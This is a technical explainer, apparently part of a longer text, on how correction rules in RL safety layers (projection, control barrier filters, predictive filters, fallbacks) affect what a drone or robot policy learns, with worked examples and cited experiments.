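# How the correction rule in a safety layer shapes what a reinforcement-learning agent learns

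## What a safety layer changes for the learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on a system, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to raise its scores. On a physical machine, some of the trials end in a crash. To prevent this, engineers put a safety layer between the agent and the machine. The layer uses a function called the correction rule to convert the agent's action into one that is safe according to a model of the machine. Different correction rules can all prevent crashes, but they have different effects on what the agent learns.

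### The learning problem

Our example is a drone that has to stay inside a room. Researchers often simplify the drone so that it flies only in a vertical plane, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) do in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the drone's state consists of six numbers: its horizontal and vertical position, its speed in both directions, its tilt, and the rate at which the tilt changes. The agent outputs an action, which here is one number for the thrust and one for the tilt. The drone then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. Krasowski and colleagues give the highest reward for hovering still at a fixed point, and the reward shrinks exponentially as the state moves away from that target.

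The agent's goal is the long-run total, called the return, in which later rewards count for less:

g = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward counts for a little over a third as much if it arrives a hundred steps later.

The policy is the function that turns a state into an action. It is now usually a neural network with weights θ. A deterministic policy, μ(s), always gives the same action in the same state. A stochastic policy, π(a | s), gives each possible action a probability, and the agent samples from these. A hovering drone with a stochastic policy will therefore sometimes push slightly harder or softer than usual and collect data on the result.

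A second network, the critic, estimates the return. Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s if the policy picks all later actions, and V(s) is the expected return if the policy also picks the action in s. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state. Using only recorded steps, the training algorithm compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next step, and adjusts the critic's weights to narrow the gap.

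### Why the next step is not enough

The safety requirement for the drone is that it never touches a wall. Because the drone has momentum, an action can be unsafe even if the drone is still clear of the walls one step later. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works this out for a robot that moves along a line toward a wall. If the robot approaches at speed v and can brake at no more than ū, it needs a distance of v²/(2ū) to stop. If it is any closer than that, a collision is already certain.

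Suppose the drone is 1.15 metres from the wall, flying toward it at 2 metres per second, and can speed up or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it can still avoid the wall. The agent picks a new acceleration every tenth of a second. Even full acceleration toward the wall would leave the drone 94 centimetres away after the next step, so a test that checked only that step would allow every action. But coasting would leave the drone 95 centimetres from the wall when it needs 1 metre to stop. Braking at between about 0.48 and 2 metres per second squared during this step is safe, and anything less makes a crash inevitable.

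The general definition of a safe action uses a control-invariant set, which is a set of collision-free states where at least one available action always keeps the agent in the set. A drone that starts inside can therefore stay inside forever. The largest such set contains every state from which the drone can still stay safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe actions in a state as those whose every possible next state lies in this largest set. This excludes an action that keeps the drone in the set only if there is no gust of wind. The test checks only the next state, but it accounts for the whole future because the drone can stay safe indefinitely from any state in the set.

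Computing the largest set is the hard part. It takes only a line of algebra for the braking example, but the standard numerical method for machines in general fills in a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, and Oh and colleagues put it at six, which is how many the flat drone has. A drone that flies in three dimensions has about twelve. Derajić replaces the grid with a tree search that supplies training data for a neural network. This produces safety functions for systems with up to 13 state variables, though they are candidates rather than certified boundaries.

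Designers who want a proof usually settle for a smaller control-invariant set that they can compute. As Krasowski and colleagues point out, the test may then reject a safe action, but it never passes an unsafe one. The agent loses some freedom of movement, and the guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the real machine can do. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a real Crazyflie quadrotor along a figure-eight path. Constraint violations during training fell from 47.7 percent with standard training to 2.7 percent in the best setting with a safety layer, which added about two milliseconds of computation per step.

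### Checking one action or describing them all

Which correction rules are available depends on whether a designer can describe the whole set of safe actions or only check whether a single action is safe.

A simulation is enough to check one action. The layer applies the proposed action in the model for one step, then makes the simulated drone brake as hard as it can. If the drone stops clear of the walls, the action is safe, because the drone can keep hovering there. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that slowing down brings many kinds of robot into a known safe set. Oh and colleagues used such a check for a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without hitting anything, and they recorded no violations during training on either task over five random seeds. However, the check gives only a yes or no. A "no" may mean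 only that braking failed where a swerve would have worked, and it doesn't show which other action would have passed.

Describing the set of safe actions means writing it in a form suitable for computation, typically a list of inequalities. In the braking example, the list has only two, which require braking of at least 0.48 and at most 2. The work grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Krasowski and colleagues derive their drone's safe actions from inequalities on its state, and report that the conversion into this form requires too much computation for larger systems.

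If a safety layer can only check whether an action is safe, a designer can hand control to a fallback controller, such as one that brakes, or keep drawing actions from the policy until one passes. Searching for the nearest safe action requires constraints that an optimiser can handle. Stretching the agent's actions over the safe set, or drawing evenly from it, requires knowing the set's shape. When there is no time to build the set between two control steps, Krasowski and colleagues regard a fallback controller as the only feasible replacement for an unsafe action.

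### Four correction rules

In the earlier example, the drone is 1.15 metres from the wall. With braking counted as positive, the available actions run from −2 to 2 and the safe ones from 0.48 to 2. Suppose the policy proposes −1, which pushes the drone toward the wall.

Projection replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action, usually in Euclidean distance, so the drone brakes at 0.48. A safety filter tests the proposal using a model of the future, such as a predicted path that ends at rest. It changes the proposal only if it fails the test, in many designs by as little as possible. Remapping uses an invertible function to map the whole range of actions into the safe part. In the simplest case, the function is linear and turns −1 into 0.86, but it also moves the safe proposal of 1 to 1.62. Resampling draws again, from the policy or from another distribution, until it gets a safe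 action, which here can be anything between 0.48 and 2.

A fallback controller that brakes at full strength would carry out the action 2. The drone misses the wall in every case, but in each it flies on from a different position and speed and collects different rewards.

### How a policy improves

Most methods for continuous actions improve the policy by making small changes to θ in the direction that raises the expected return, J. Two formulas give this direction, one for each kind of policy.

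For stochastic policies the formula goes back to Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. In the form common today it reads

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

Here ∇θ is the derivative with respect to the policy's weights, and E is an average over the states and actions that come up while the policy runs. The first factor is the change in the weights that would make action *a* more likely. The advantage scales that change and sets its sign. If the drone happens to push harder than usual and does better than its average, the harder push becomes more likely.

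The original theorem uses Q instead of A. Sutton and colleagues show that one may subtract any quantity that depends only on the state. The probabilities of all actions must sum to one, so when the weights change, the total increase equals the total decrease and the subtracted quantity cancels out. The subtraction leaves the average unchanged but can greatly change the noise in an estimate from limited data, which is the reason for subtracting V.

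For deterministic policies there are no probabilities to shift. Researchers had believed that a usable gradient either did not exist in this case or required a model of the system, until Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) derived one in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*:

∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) · ∇a Q(s, a) ], with the slope taken at a = μ(s)

The factor ∇a Q is the slope of the critic in the action, which measures how much the estimated return would rise if the thrust were slightly higher. The other factor converts this into a change of the weights. If the critic has the wrong slope at the action the policy outputs, the policy moves the wrong way, even if the critic is accurate elsewhere. Silver and colleagues also prove that, under technical conditions, the stochastic formula converges to theirs as the policy's randomness goes to zero.

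The two families also tend to differ in the data they use. On-policy methods update the policy only with experience the current policy has just produced. Off-policy methods can also use experience from another source of actions, such as a noisy copy of the policy. This suits deterministic policies, which do not explore on their own.

### Proposed and executed actions

Neither formula includes a safety layer. With one in place, the policy outputs a proposed action, a, and the correction rule turns it into an executed action, φ(s, a), which is the only one that reaches the motors. In the notation of Oh and colleagues, the reward is therefore r(s, φ(s, a)), and the next state also depends on φ(s, a). But the weights θ determine the proposed action, so the learner adjusts one action while its reward comes from another. This mismatch causes most of the peculiarities of learning behind a safety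 layer.

In the stochastic formula, the log-probability belongs to the action that the policy proposed, but the advantage reflects what the drone then did. If the policy proposes −1 (a push toward the wall), projection replaces it with 0.48 (braking), and the flight goes well, the update makes −1 more likely, even though the good result came from braking.

In the deterministic formula, the problem is the critic's slope with respect to the action. A critic that takes proposed actions as input has to model the correction rule as well as the drone, because a change in the proposal affects the return only by changing the executed action, and the rule determines how much that action changes. An engineer can instead train the critic on executed actions. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a proof that such a critic estimates the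 return of the policy and layer working together. However, its slope is with respect to the executed action, while the policy outputs proposed actions. Executed actions are also awkward for on-policy methods, because a corrected action did not come from the current policy.

None of this has to lower the best result the drone can reach. Oh and colleagues consider layers that leave every safe action unchanged and replace every other action with a safe one. They prove that a policy that is optimal with such a layer achieves, when combined with it, as much reward as the best policy that is safe by itself. The proof requires the largest control-invariant set, which is seldom available. It also assumes that training can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) caution in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that an algorithm rarely finds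 an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous.

The theorem holds whichever safe action replaces an unsafe one, so projection and a fallback controller are equally good at the optimum. Any difference between them must come from training, through the gradients and data that each one produces. The theorem also doesn't determine how the policy would behave without its layer. A policy that brakes in time and one that flies at the wall until the layer stops it get the same return if their executed actions agree.

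## Projecting to the nearest safe action

When the action is a single number, as in the braking example, projection is clipping. If the action has two or more components, such as thrust and tilt, the layer has to find the nearest point in the safe region. The correction then has a direction as well as a size, and the direction determines what the policy can still learn.

### The projection problem

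Let the policy propose the action a in state s. The layer executes the action u that solves

φ(s, a) = the u that minimises ½‖u − a‖², subject to cᵢ(s, u) ≤ 0 for every i

The bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, and each function cᵢ expresses one safety constraint. If the proposal already satisfies every constraint, the layer leaves it unchanged. The nearest point is unique if the safe set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the set is not convex, several points can be equally near, such as swerving left and swerving right around a pillar. Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex set for this reason, and consider the assumption mild because designers usually build convex approximations.

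With a single linear constraint, n·u ≤ b, the solution is a formula:

φ(s, a) = a − max(0, (n·a − b) / ‖n‖²) n

The vector n is perpendicular to the boundary and points out of the safe set. The layer measures how far the proposal overshoots the boundary and moves the proposal back that far along n.

With several linear constraints, finding the nearest safe action is a quadratic program, which needs a numerical solver. Curved constraints need a more general convex solver. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that projection made 10,000 steps of training on a simulated pendulum 4.5 to 5.1 times slower, depending on the learning algorithm. They used general-purpose optimisation software and expect a custom solver to reduce the slowdown.

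### Differentiating the projection

A deterministic policy improves by following the slope of the return back to its weights. With a projection in between, the chain rule also needs the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix of derivatives that describes how the executed action moves when the proposal moves. A solver returns only the executed action, with no formula to differentiate. But every solution satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, and these can be differentiated instead:

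u − a + Σ λᵢ ∇cᵢ(s, u) = 0

λᵢ ≥ 0,  cᵢ(s, u) ≤ 0,  λᵢ cᵢ(s, u) = 0

The last equation allows a multiplier λᵢ to be positive only if u lies on the boundary of constraint i, in which case the constraint is called active. By the first equation, the correction a − u is then a non-negatively weighted sum of the active constraints' outward normals.

Now shift the proposal by a tiny amount da. Except in borderline cases, the same constraints stay active. If they are linear with normals nᵢ, the executed action shifts by an amount du that satisfies

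du − da + Σ dλᵢ nᵢ = 0,  nᵢ·du = 0 for every active i

The second equation confines du to directions along the boundary. Let the columns of a matrix N be perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions. Multiplying the first equation by Nᵀ removes the normals and leaves

du = N Nᵀ da

The executed action therefore moves only by the part of the shift that runs along the boundary.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive the general version, which also covers curved constraints:

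M = N (Nᵀ H N)⁻¹ Nᵀ,  with H = I + Σ λᵢ ∇²cᵢ

If the constraints are linear, their second derivatives are zero, so H is the identity matrix I and M reduces to N Nᵀ. The derivation relies on the implicit function theorem, which guarantees that the derivative exists if the normals of the active constraints are linearly independent and the solution is a strict minimum. The derivation fails for a proposal exactly on the boundary, but Gros and colleagues disregard such proposals because they have zero probability.

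Curvature weakens the derivative further. If the safe set is a disc of radius r and the proposal lies outside it, at distance R from its centre, then moving the proposal sideways moves the executed action only r/R times as far. When R is twice r, the projection halves the sideways slope and removes the slope toward the centre.

### The gradient that reaches the policy

With M in place, the deterministic policy gradient becomes

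∇θ J = E[ ∇θ μ(s) · M · ∇u Q(s, u) ], with the slope taken at u = φ(s, μ(s))

Gros and colleagues show that leaving out M generally biases the gradient estimate, and they recommend computing M. But even with the exact gradient, the policy can get stuck at a poor action.

Suppose an action has two components and is safe if u₁ is at most 1. The return is −(u₁ − 0.2)² − (u₂ − 1)², so the best action is (0.2, 1), which is safe and earns 0. The policy proposes (2, 0.5), and the layer executes (1, 0.5). At the executed action the slope of the return is (−1.6, 1.0), which means that the agent should reduce u₁ and raise u₂. The boundary runs in the u₂ direction, so N is the vector (0, 1) and M is

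[ 0  0 ]
[ 0  1 ]

Only (0, 1.0) reaches the policy. The second component of the proposal gradually rises to 1, while the first stays at 2. The policy settles at the proposal (2, 1), and the layer executes (1, 1), which earns −0.64. A policy that started at (0.9, 0.5) would have reached the best action, because M is the identity inside the safe set and the whole slope reaches the policy.

The calculation is correct. If the first component of the proposal fell from 2 to 1.9, the drone would do the same thing and earn the same return, so the true derivative is zero. The proposal would have to move a whole unit to the left before anything changed, and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes.

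Leaving out M would help here, because the full slope, (−1.6, 1.0), would pull the proposal back over the boundary and on to the best action. However, if the best action were at u₁ = 3, leaving out M would push the proposal further and further out of the safe set without changing what the drone does. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so this push would also disturb its actions in other states.

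The deleted part of the slope therefore matters most when the best safe action lies in the interior of the safe set. If the best safe action lies on a flat boundary, the slope of the return there points straight out of the set, and the agent can find the action by moving along the boundary.

### Action aliasing

Markgraf and colleagues use the term action aliasing for the underlying problem: many proposals lead to one executed action, so they all earn the same return. The normal cone describes which proposals these are. At a point u* on the boundary of a convex safe set, it consists of every vector n for which

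n·(u − u*) ≤ 0 for every safe action u

These are the directions that lead away from the whole safe set. If the layer receives u* plus any vector from this cone, it executes u*. On a flat side the cone is a single ray, so in the example the proposals (1.01, 1), (2, 1) and (50, 1) all become (1, 1).

At a corner, the cone is a wedge. Suppose u₂ must also be at most 1, and the best action is now (0.2, 0.3). The policy proposes (2, 1.5) and the layer executes (1, 1), where the slope is (−1.6, −1.4). Both constraints are active and no direction runs along both boundaries, so M is zero. The policy receives no gradient, although both components of its proposal should decrease. More generally, each independent active constraint removes one dimension from the gradient. If a robot has six motors and the policy exceeds the limits of four, it can learn about only the other two in that state.

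Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. Their simplest case is a policy with one output that must not be negative. Projection then replaces every negative output with zero, as a rectified linear unit does, and such units are known to stop learning when their input stays negative. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the network is likely to propose actions far from the safe set.

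Walter and colleagues prove that for safe sets in the shape of a zonotope, a kind of symmetric polytope, the projection's Jacobian has less than full rank at every unsafe proposal where it exists. Their experiments isolate the effect well because their learning algorithm differentiates through a simulator and so depends less on a critic's estimate of the slope. In their pendulum task, the action is a single number, so projection removes the entire gradient when the proposal is unsafe. Two of ten training runs with projection failed to converge, compared with one of ten without a safety layer. They attribute the increase to the lost gradient, but a difference of one run is weak evidence.

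The results are clearer for a simulated quadrotor, where projection lowered the average return from −157 to −333 and several runs learned very slowly or stalled. The missing slope does the most harm when the best action is safe, as it usually is in this balancing task. In a third task, managing a household's battery and heat pump, projection raised the return from about −114,000 to −89,000. Walter and colleagues suggest that weaker gradients may have stabilised learning in this very noisy task.

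In a navigation task with obstacles, Markgraf and colleagues fixed one state, trained a critic for it, and updated the policy 50 times through the projection. The policy slid along the boundary of the safe set and got stuck at a corner. Several full training runs with a deterministic policy failed to converge in the quadrotor, energy system and navigation tasks, but there were few problems in the pendulum task.

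### Policies that sample their actions

A stochastic policy needs different mathematics. Projection moves every unsafe sample onto the boundary, so the executed actions pile up there and no longer have an ordinary probability density. The log-probability of an executed action is then undefined. Gros and colleagues prove that the learner can use the log-probability of the proposal instead, provided that the advantage belongs to the executed action:

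∇θ J = E[ ∇θ log π(a | s) · A(s, φ(s, a)) ]

The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that keeps actions slightly inside the safe set. This approximation is locally invertible, so the standard rule for transforming a probability density applies. The rule introduces a correction factor that doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The proof then lets the approximation approach the exact projection. The simulation, a two-dimensional linear system that had to stay inside a circle, illustrates the result but is too simple to show how well the method works on a robot.

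The formula contains no Jacobian, so the policy doesn't have to get stuck. But aliased proposals still have equal advantages, so the learner can discover that a smaller u₁ is better only if some samples fall inside the safe set. In the half-plane example, if the policy samples around (2, 0.5) with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each component, about 2.3 percent of its proposals have u₁ below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.25, only about 3 in 100,000 do, and in practice the policy is as stuck as a deterministic one.

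### When the nearest safe action is not the best one

Some agents, such as those that use Q-learning, have no policy network. A Q-learning agent learns Q and takes the action with the highest estimated return. Gros and colleagues show that if this action is unsafe, projecting it to the nearest safe action can miss the best safe action, even if Q is exactly right.

Suppose that u₁ must again be at most 1, and let the return be

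−(x² + y² + 1.6xy), with x = u₁ − 2 and y = u₂

Without the constraint, the best action is (2, 0), which earns 0. The nearest safe action is (1, 0), which earns −1. But the return along the boundary x = 1 is −(1 + y² − 1.6y), which is highest at y = 0.8, so the safe action (1, 0.8) earns more, at −0.36.

Projection misses the best safe action because the return falls faster in some directions than in others. Its contour lines are long, tilted ellipses, so an agent that has to reduce u₁ can recover much of the loss by raising u₂. Euclidean distance doesn't account for this trade-off. If the contours were circles, as in the earlier example, the nearest safe action would also be the best.

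A policy trained through the projection would get this case right. At the executed action (1, 0), the slope of the return is (2, 1.6), but only the second component, (0, 1.6), reaches the policy. The proposal moves from (2, 0) to (2, 0.8), and the layer executes (1, 0.8). This policy accounts for the projection while it learns, whereas the Q-learning agent first chooses an action as if there were no constraint.

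The remedy of Gros and colleagues is to drop the projection and maximise Q inside the safe set:

π(s) = the u that maximises Q(s, u), subject to cᵢ(s, u) ≤ 0 for every i

If Q is correct for all safe actions, this policy is the best safe policy, since no other safe action has a higher value in any state. During training, Q-learning must also consider only safe actions when it finds the highest value in the next state, which is part of its target.

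The constraint also protects the agent from errors in Q. Since the layer lets only safe actions through, the agent has no data on unsafe ones, and its estimates for them are extrapolations. A high value outside the safe set may be an error, and projecting from that action would start from a meaningless point. The disadvantage is that the search is computationally harder. Projection onto a convex set has a single solution that standard solvers find reliably, but a neural network's estimate of Q can have many local peaks.

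### Separating the policy update from the projection

For agents with a policy network, Lin and colleagues avoid the Jacobian by using the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for maximising a function over a convex set. From a point inside the set, the method finds the point in the set farthest in the direction of the gradient and moves part of the way toward it. Because the set is convex, the new point is also inside it and needs no projection.

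In the simplest version, the algorithm stores one action for each state and applies this step to each action. Assuming an exact critic, Lin and colleagues prove that the policy never gets worse between updates and that it converges to a stationary point, where no small safe change improves the policy.

A neural network's output can lie outside the safe set, so their version for networks has three steps:

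1. Project the proposal to get a safe starting point, p.
2. Find the safe action v that lies farthest in the direction of the critic's slope at p, and compute a reference action, p + α(v − p), where α is a small step size.
3. Change the network's weights by one gradient step that brings its proposal closer to the reference action, as measured by squared error.

The algorithm uses the projection to compute a target but never differentiates the projection. In the half-plane example, suppose both components can range from −3 to 3. The proposal (2, 0.5) gives the starting point (1, 0.5), where the slope is (−1.6, 1.0). The safe action farthest in that direction is the corner (−3, 3). With α = 0.05, the value Lin and colleagues used in most tasks, the reference action is (0.8, 0.625). The network learns to lower the first component from 2 toward 0.8, which it could not learn from the projected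 gradient.

Much of this pull is independent of the critic. If α were zero, the reference action would be the projection p, and the third step would only reduce the distance between the proposal and p. The method therefore implicitly penalizes the size of the correction.

The 2021 experiments compared this method with two ways of adding projection to DDPG, a standard algorithm for deterministic neural policies. The first variant leaves the projection out of the gradient. It trains the critic on executed actions but takes the critic's slope at the proposed action. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) points out that this critic is never trained on unsafe proposals, so it is unlikely to learn their values. The second variant, OptLayer, differentiates through the projection. The table gives the average return at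 the end of training over five random seeds.

| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection left out of the gradient | Gradient through the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, five stations | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Network traffic | 13,771 | 1,514 | 1,668 |
| Reacher (two-joint robot arm) | −4.76 | −11.15 | −7.25 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 6,513 | 2,747 | 1,399 |

Lin and colleagues also measured the gradient directly in the bike-sharing task, where the agent distributes 150 bikes among stations of limited capacity. The gradient was never zero on the executed-action side of OptLayer, but it was close to zero on the proposed-action side for most of training, and the policy learned almost nothing.

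The table somewhat overstates OptLayer's disadvantage. Because OptLayer was slow, Lin and colleagues updated its policy only once every 50 steps in the bike-sharing and robot tasks. The network task is the fairest comparison because they used this schedule for every method, and there the Frank-Wolfe method still earned about eight times as much as OptLayer.

The Frank-Wolfe policy also relied less on the safety layer. In HalfCheetah, where the constraint limits the total power of the joints, its actions exceeded that limit before projection on 3 percent of training steps. The figure was more than 75 percent for three standard algorithms that used projection without any other adjustment.

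### Later work

Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), two of whom were on the 2021 team, tested the method again on eight tasks in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*. Between 73 and 99 percent of the trained policies' proposed actions satisfied the constraints, but the returns were not always high. Training also took a lot of computation, because the algorithm solves optimisation problems for every state in every batch. The researchers proposed a replacement that draws new actions when a proposal is unsafe and penalises unsafe proposals. In most cases it needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programs than the methods they compared it with.

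Other researchers still differentiate through the projection but add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. Its gradient points back toward the safe set, which is the direction that M deletes. With this penalty, the quadrotor policies of Walter and colleagues performed about as well as policies trained without a safety layer. One of ten pendulum runs still failed, and Walter and colleagues suspect that they set the penalty's weight too low.

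Markgraf and colleagues also found that such a term reduced the convergence failures in their experiments. The remaining drawback is computing time, because training through the projection took 3 to 12 times as long as training with the same layer outside the policy, where the learner needs no Jacobian. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer differentiable solvers to narrow the gap.

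## Filters that look ahead

Projection needs a description of the safe actions in the current state, which a safety filter derives from a model of how the system moves. A control-barrier-function filter limits how fast the system may approach the edge of a safe region, while a predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a safe state. Both normally execute the action nearest to the agent's proposed action that passes their test, so each is a projection onto a set that changes with the system's state.

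### Limiting the approach to the edge

A control barrier function, h(s), measures how much safety margin is left in state s. It is zero on the edge of a control-invariant set, positive inside and negative outside. For the drone flying at a wall, one such function is

h = d − v²/4

Here d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed toward it. The drone can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is v²/4.

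The drone stays in the set as long as h never falls while it is zero. A filter built on that fact alone would act only at the very edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a condition that applies throughout the set. In its simplest form it is

dh/dt ≥ −κh

The margin h may shrink at a rate of at most κh, where κ is a positive constant, so it decays no faster than an exponential and never reaches zero. The general version replaces κh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.

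The condition becomes easy to enforce if the system is control-affine, which means that the action enters its equations linearly:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u

By the chain rule, dh/dt is then linear in u as well, and the filter solves

φ(s, a) = the u that minimises ½‖u − a‖², subject to ∇h(s)·f(s) + ∇h(s)·g(s)u ≥ −κh(s)

This is a quadratic program with one linear constraint. If the action has no other limits, the formula for projecting onto a half-space solves it directly. *HULK* (2026) uses this kind of closed-form solution to filter a simulated humanoid's joint targets, which avoids running a solver inside the training loop. Because the filter is a projection, it also loses the gradient across the boundary.

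For the drone, d falls at rate v and v falls at rate u, where positive u means braking. Therefore dh/dt = −v + vu/2, which is u − 2 at 2 metres per second. At 1.15 metres from the wall, the margin h is 0.15, so the filter requires u ≥ 2 − 0.15κ. Suppose the policy again proposes u = −1, a push toward the wall.

| κ (per second) | Distance at which the filter begins to correct −1, at 2 m/s | Executed action at 1.15 m and 2 m/s |
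|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 m | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.75 m | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.30 m | 0.50 |

The filter with κ = 1 brakes hardest in the last column, but a drone that had flown with this filter from the start would not reach that state. If it passes the 4-metre mark at 2 metres per second and the policy keeps proposing −1, the filter slows it to about 1.4 metres per second by the time it is 1.15 metres from the wall, and never brakes harder than about 1.1. With κ = 10, the same drone keeps speeding up until it is about 2.3 metres from the wall, moving at 2.7 metres per second, and soon afterwards it needs almost full braking. A designer can therefore use κ to choose between early, gentle correction and late, hard correction.

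With κ = 10, the filter nearly matches the projection in the earlier example, which braked at 0.48. Steps last a tenth of a second, so this setting lets the drone use up roughly its whole margin in one step. At κ = 20, the formula lets the proposal −1 through, and one step at that acceleration makes a crash inevitable. The guarantee applies to a filter that corrects continuously, so one that acts in steps needs a discrete-time condition or a low enough κ.

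### Where the barrier comes from

The braking example has a formula for h, but most machines do not. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends classical methods for systems with few dimensions and known equations, and learned functions for systems with many dimensions. It also warns that action limits make a barrier harder to design by hand, because the function must leave enough braking power in every state.

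Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learn the constraint itself. For a control-affine system, they separate acceptable from unacceptable actions with a flat boundary whose position depends on the state. A neural network outputs a vector inside a unit ball. The vector's direction sets the boundary's orientation, and its length sets how many actions the boundary excludes. The network trains inside a learned model of the system, where it is rewarded for avoiding failures and states in which the model is uncertain, and penalized for excluding more actions than necessary. New data then improves the model, so the next filter can be less strict.

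In simulations of a cart with a pole and a walking robot, the filter reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established safe-learning methods. It keeps the agent safe with high probability, but only over a limited horizon and only where the learned model is accurate.

### Planning a way out

A predictive filter needs no barrier function for the whole state space. It uses a model F of the system to plan H steps ahead:

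minimise ‖u₀ − a‖² over u₀, u₁, …, u_{H−1}

subject to

- s₀ = s, and sᵢ₊₁ = F(sᵢ, uᵢ) for i = 0, …, H − 1
- every sᵢ satisfies the safety constraints, and every uᵢ is within the action limits
- s_H lies in the terminal set

The terminal set is a small control-invariant set with a known controller that keeps the system inside it. For the drone, it could be the set of states in which the drone hovers motionless, clear of the wall. The filter executes only u₀. At the next step it receives a new proposal and plans again, so the later actions only show that a safe path to the terminal set exists.

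The horizon limits which actions the filter can approve. With H = 5 and steps of a tenth of a second, the drone can slow down by only 1 metre per second before the plan ends. The filter must therefore reject any action that leads to a speed above 1 metre per second, even in the middle of a large room. A longer horizon gives the policy more freedom but takes more computation.

A real drone will not follow the plan exactly. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) assume a known bound on the model's error and plan with the set of all states the drone might be in, every one of which must satisfy the constraints. They show that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too. The proof constructs a valid plan for each new state by taking the plan from the previous step, dropping the action already executed, and appending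 one action from the terminal controller.

The barrier filter does most of its computation before the flight, whereas the predictive filter does most of it during the flight. In Derajić's robot navigation experiments, a barrier filter ran 200 times per second, while a predictive controller that constrained the end of its planned path ran 20 times per second. A predictive filter is easier to adapt when the constraints change during operation, because it solves only for the current state.

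The objective above counts only the change to the first action, so the filter intervenes only at the last moment. In the drone example with an accurate model, it would execute 0.48 and use up the entire margin, so the drone would then have to brake at its maximum of 2 until it stopped.

### When no action passes

Suppose a gust leaves the drone, travelling at 2 metres per second, with 5 centimetres less room than it needs to stop. The barrier condition with κ = 1 requires braking at 2.05 metres per second squared, but the drone can manage only 2, so the quadratic program has no solution. The same happens if two constraints conflict, for example because braking for one obstacle would put the drone in the path of another. Ames and colleagues show that the barrier condition steers a system back into the safe set after a disturbance, but this requires an action strong enough to satisfy the condition.

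A common remedy is to add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the condition for a large penalty. The program then always returns an action, but Derajić points out that the guarantee holds only while the slack is zero. In Derajić's tests on a ground robot, the barrier value briefly became negative, but an extra physical margin around the obstacles prevented a collision while the filter restored a positive value.

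Other filters switch to a fallback controller. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to look for a nearby action that a learned safety critic accepts. If it finds none, it executes the action of a learned fallback policy. When a predictive filter's solver fails or runs out of time, the filter can instead follow the rest of its last valid plan, which still leads to the terminal set.

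The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists three requirements for switching to a fallback: a justified region from which the fallback can recover, enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching, and rules for returning control. At 2 metres per second, the drone travels 10 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay, which uses up two thirds of the margin it had at 1.15 metres.

Some designs use the fallback as their only correction. They let the policy act freely until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then override the policy completely. Wang and colleagues describe this as least restrictive in principle but note that it can make the motion erratic.

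### Chattering

Suppose the drone is 1.15 metres from the wall and moving toward it at 2 metres per second. The policy always proposes an acceleration of −1, which is toward the wall, and the filter brakes at 2 whenever that proposal is unsafe. The filter brakes for six steps. By then the drone has slowed enough for one push toward the wall to be safe, so the filter allows it. That push uses up most of the margin, and the filter brakes for another four steps. The acceleration jumps between 2 and −1 because the policy proposes the same thing regardless of the filter.

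This oscillation between proposed and corrected actions is called chattering. It wastes effort and can undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that engineers usually identify a machine's model from smoother movements, so the assumed error bound may not hold when commands change this quickly. A barrier filter reduces the problem by correcting gradually, but it can still chatter. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the action from a barrier program is Lipschitz continuous in the state, so the action doesn't jump between neighbouring states.

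For predictive filters, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues change the objective so that it also counts later corrections:

minimise Σ w(j) ‖uⱼ − π(sⱼ)‖², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1

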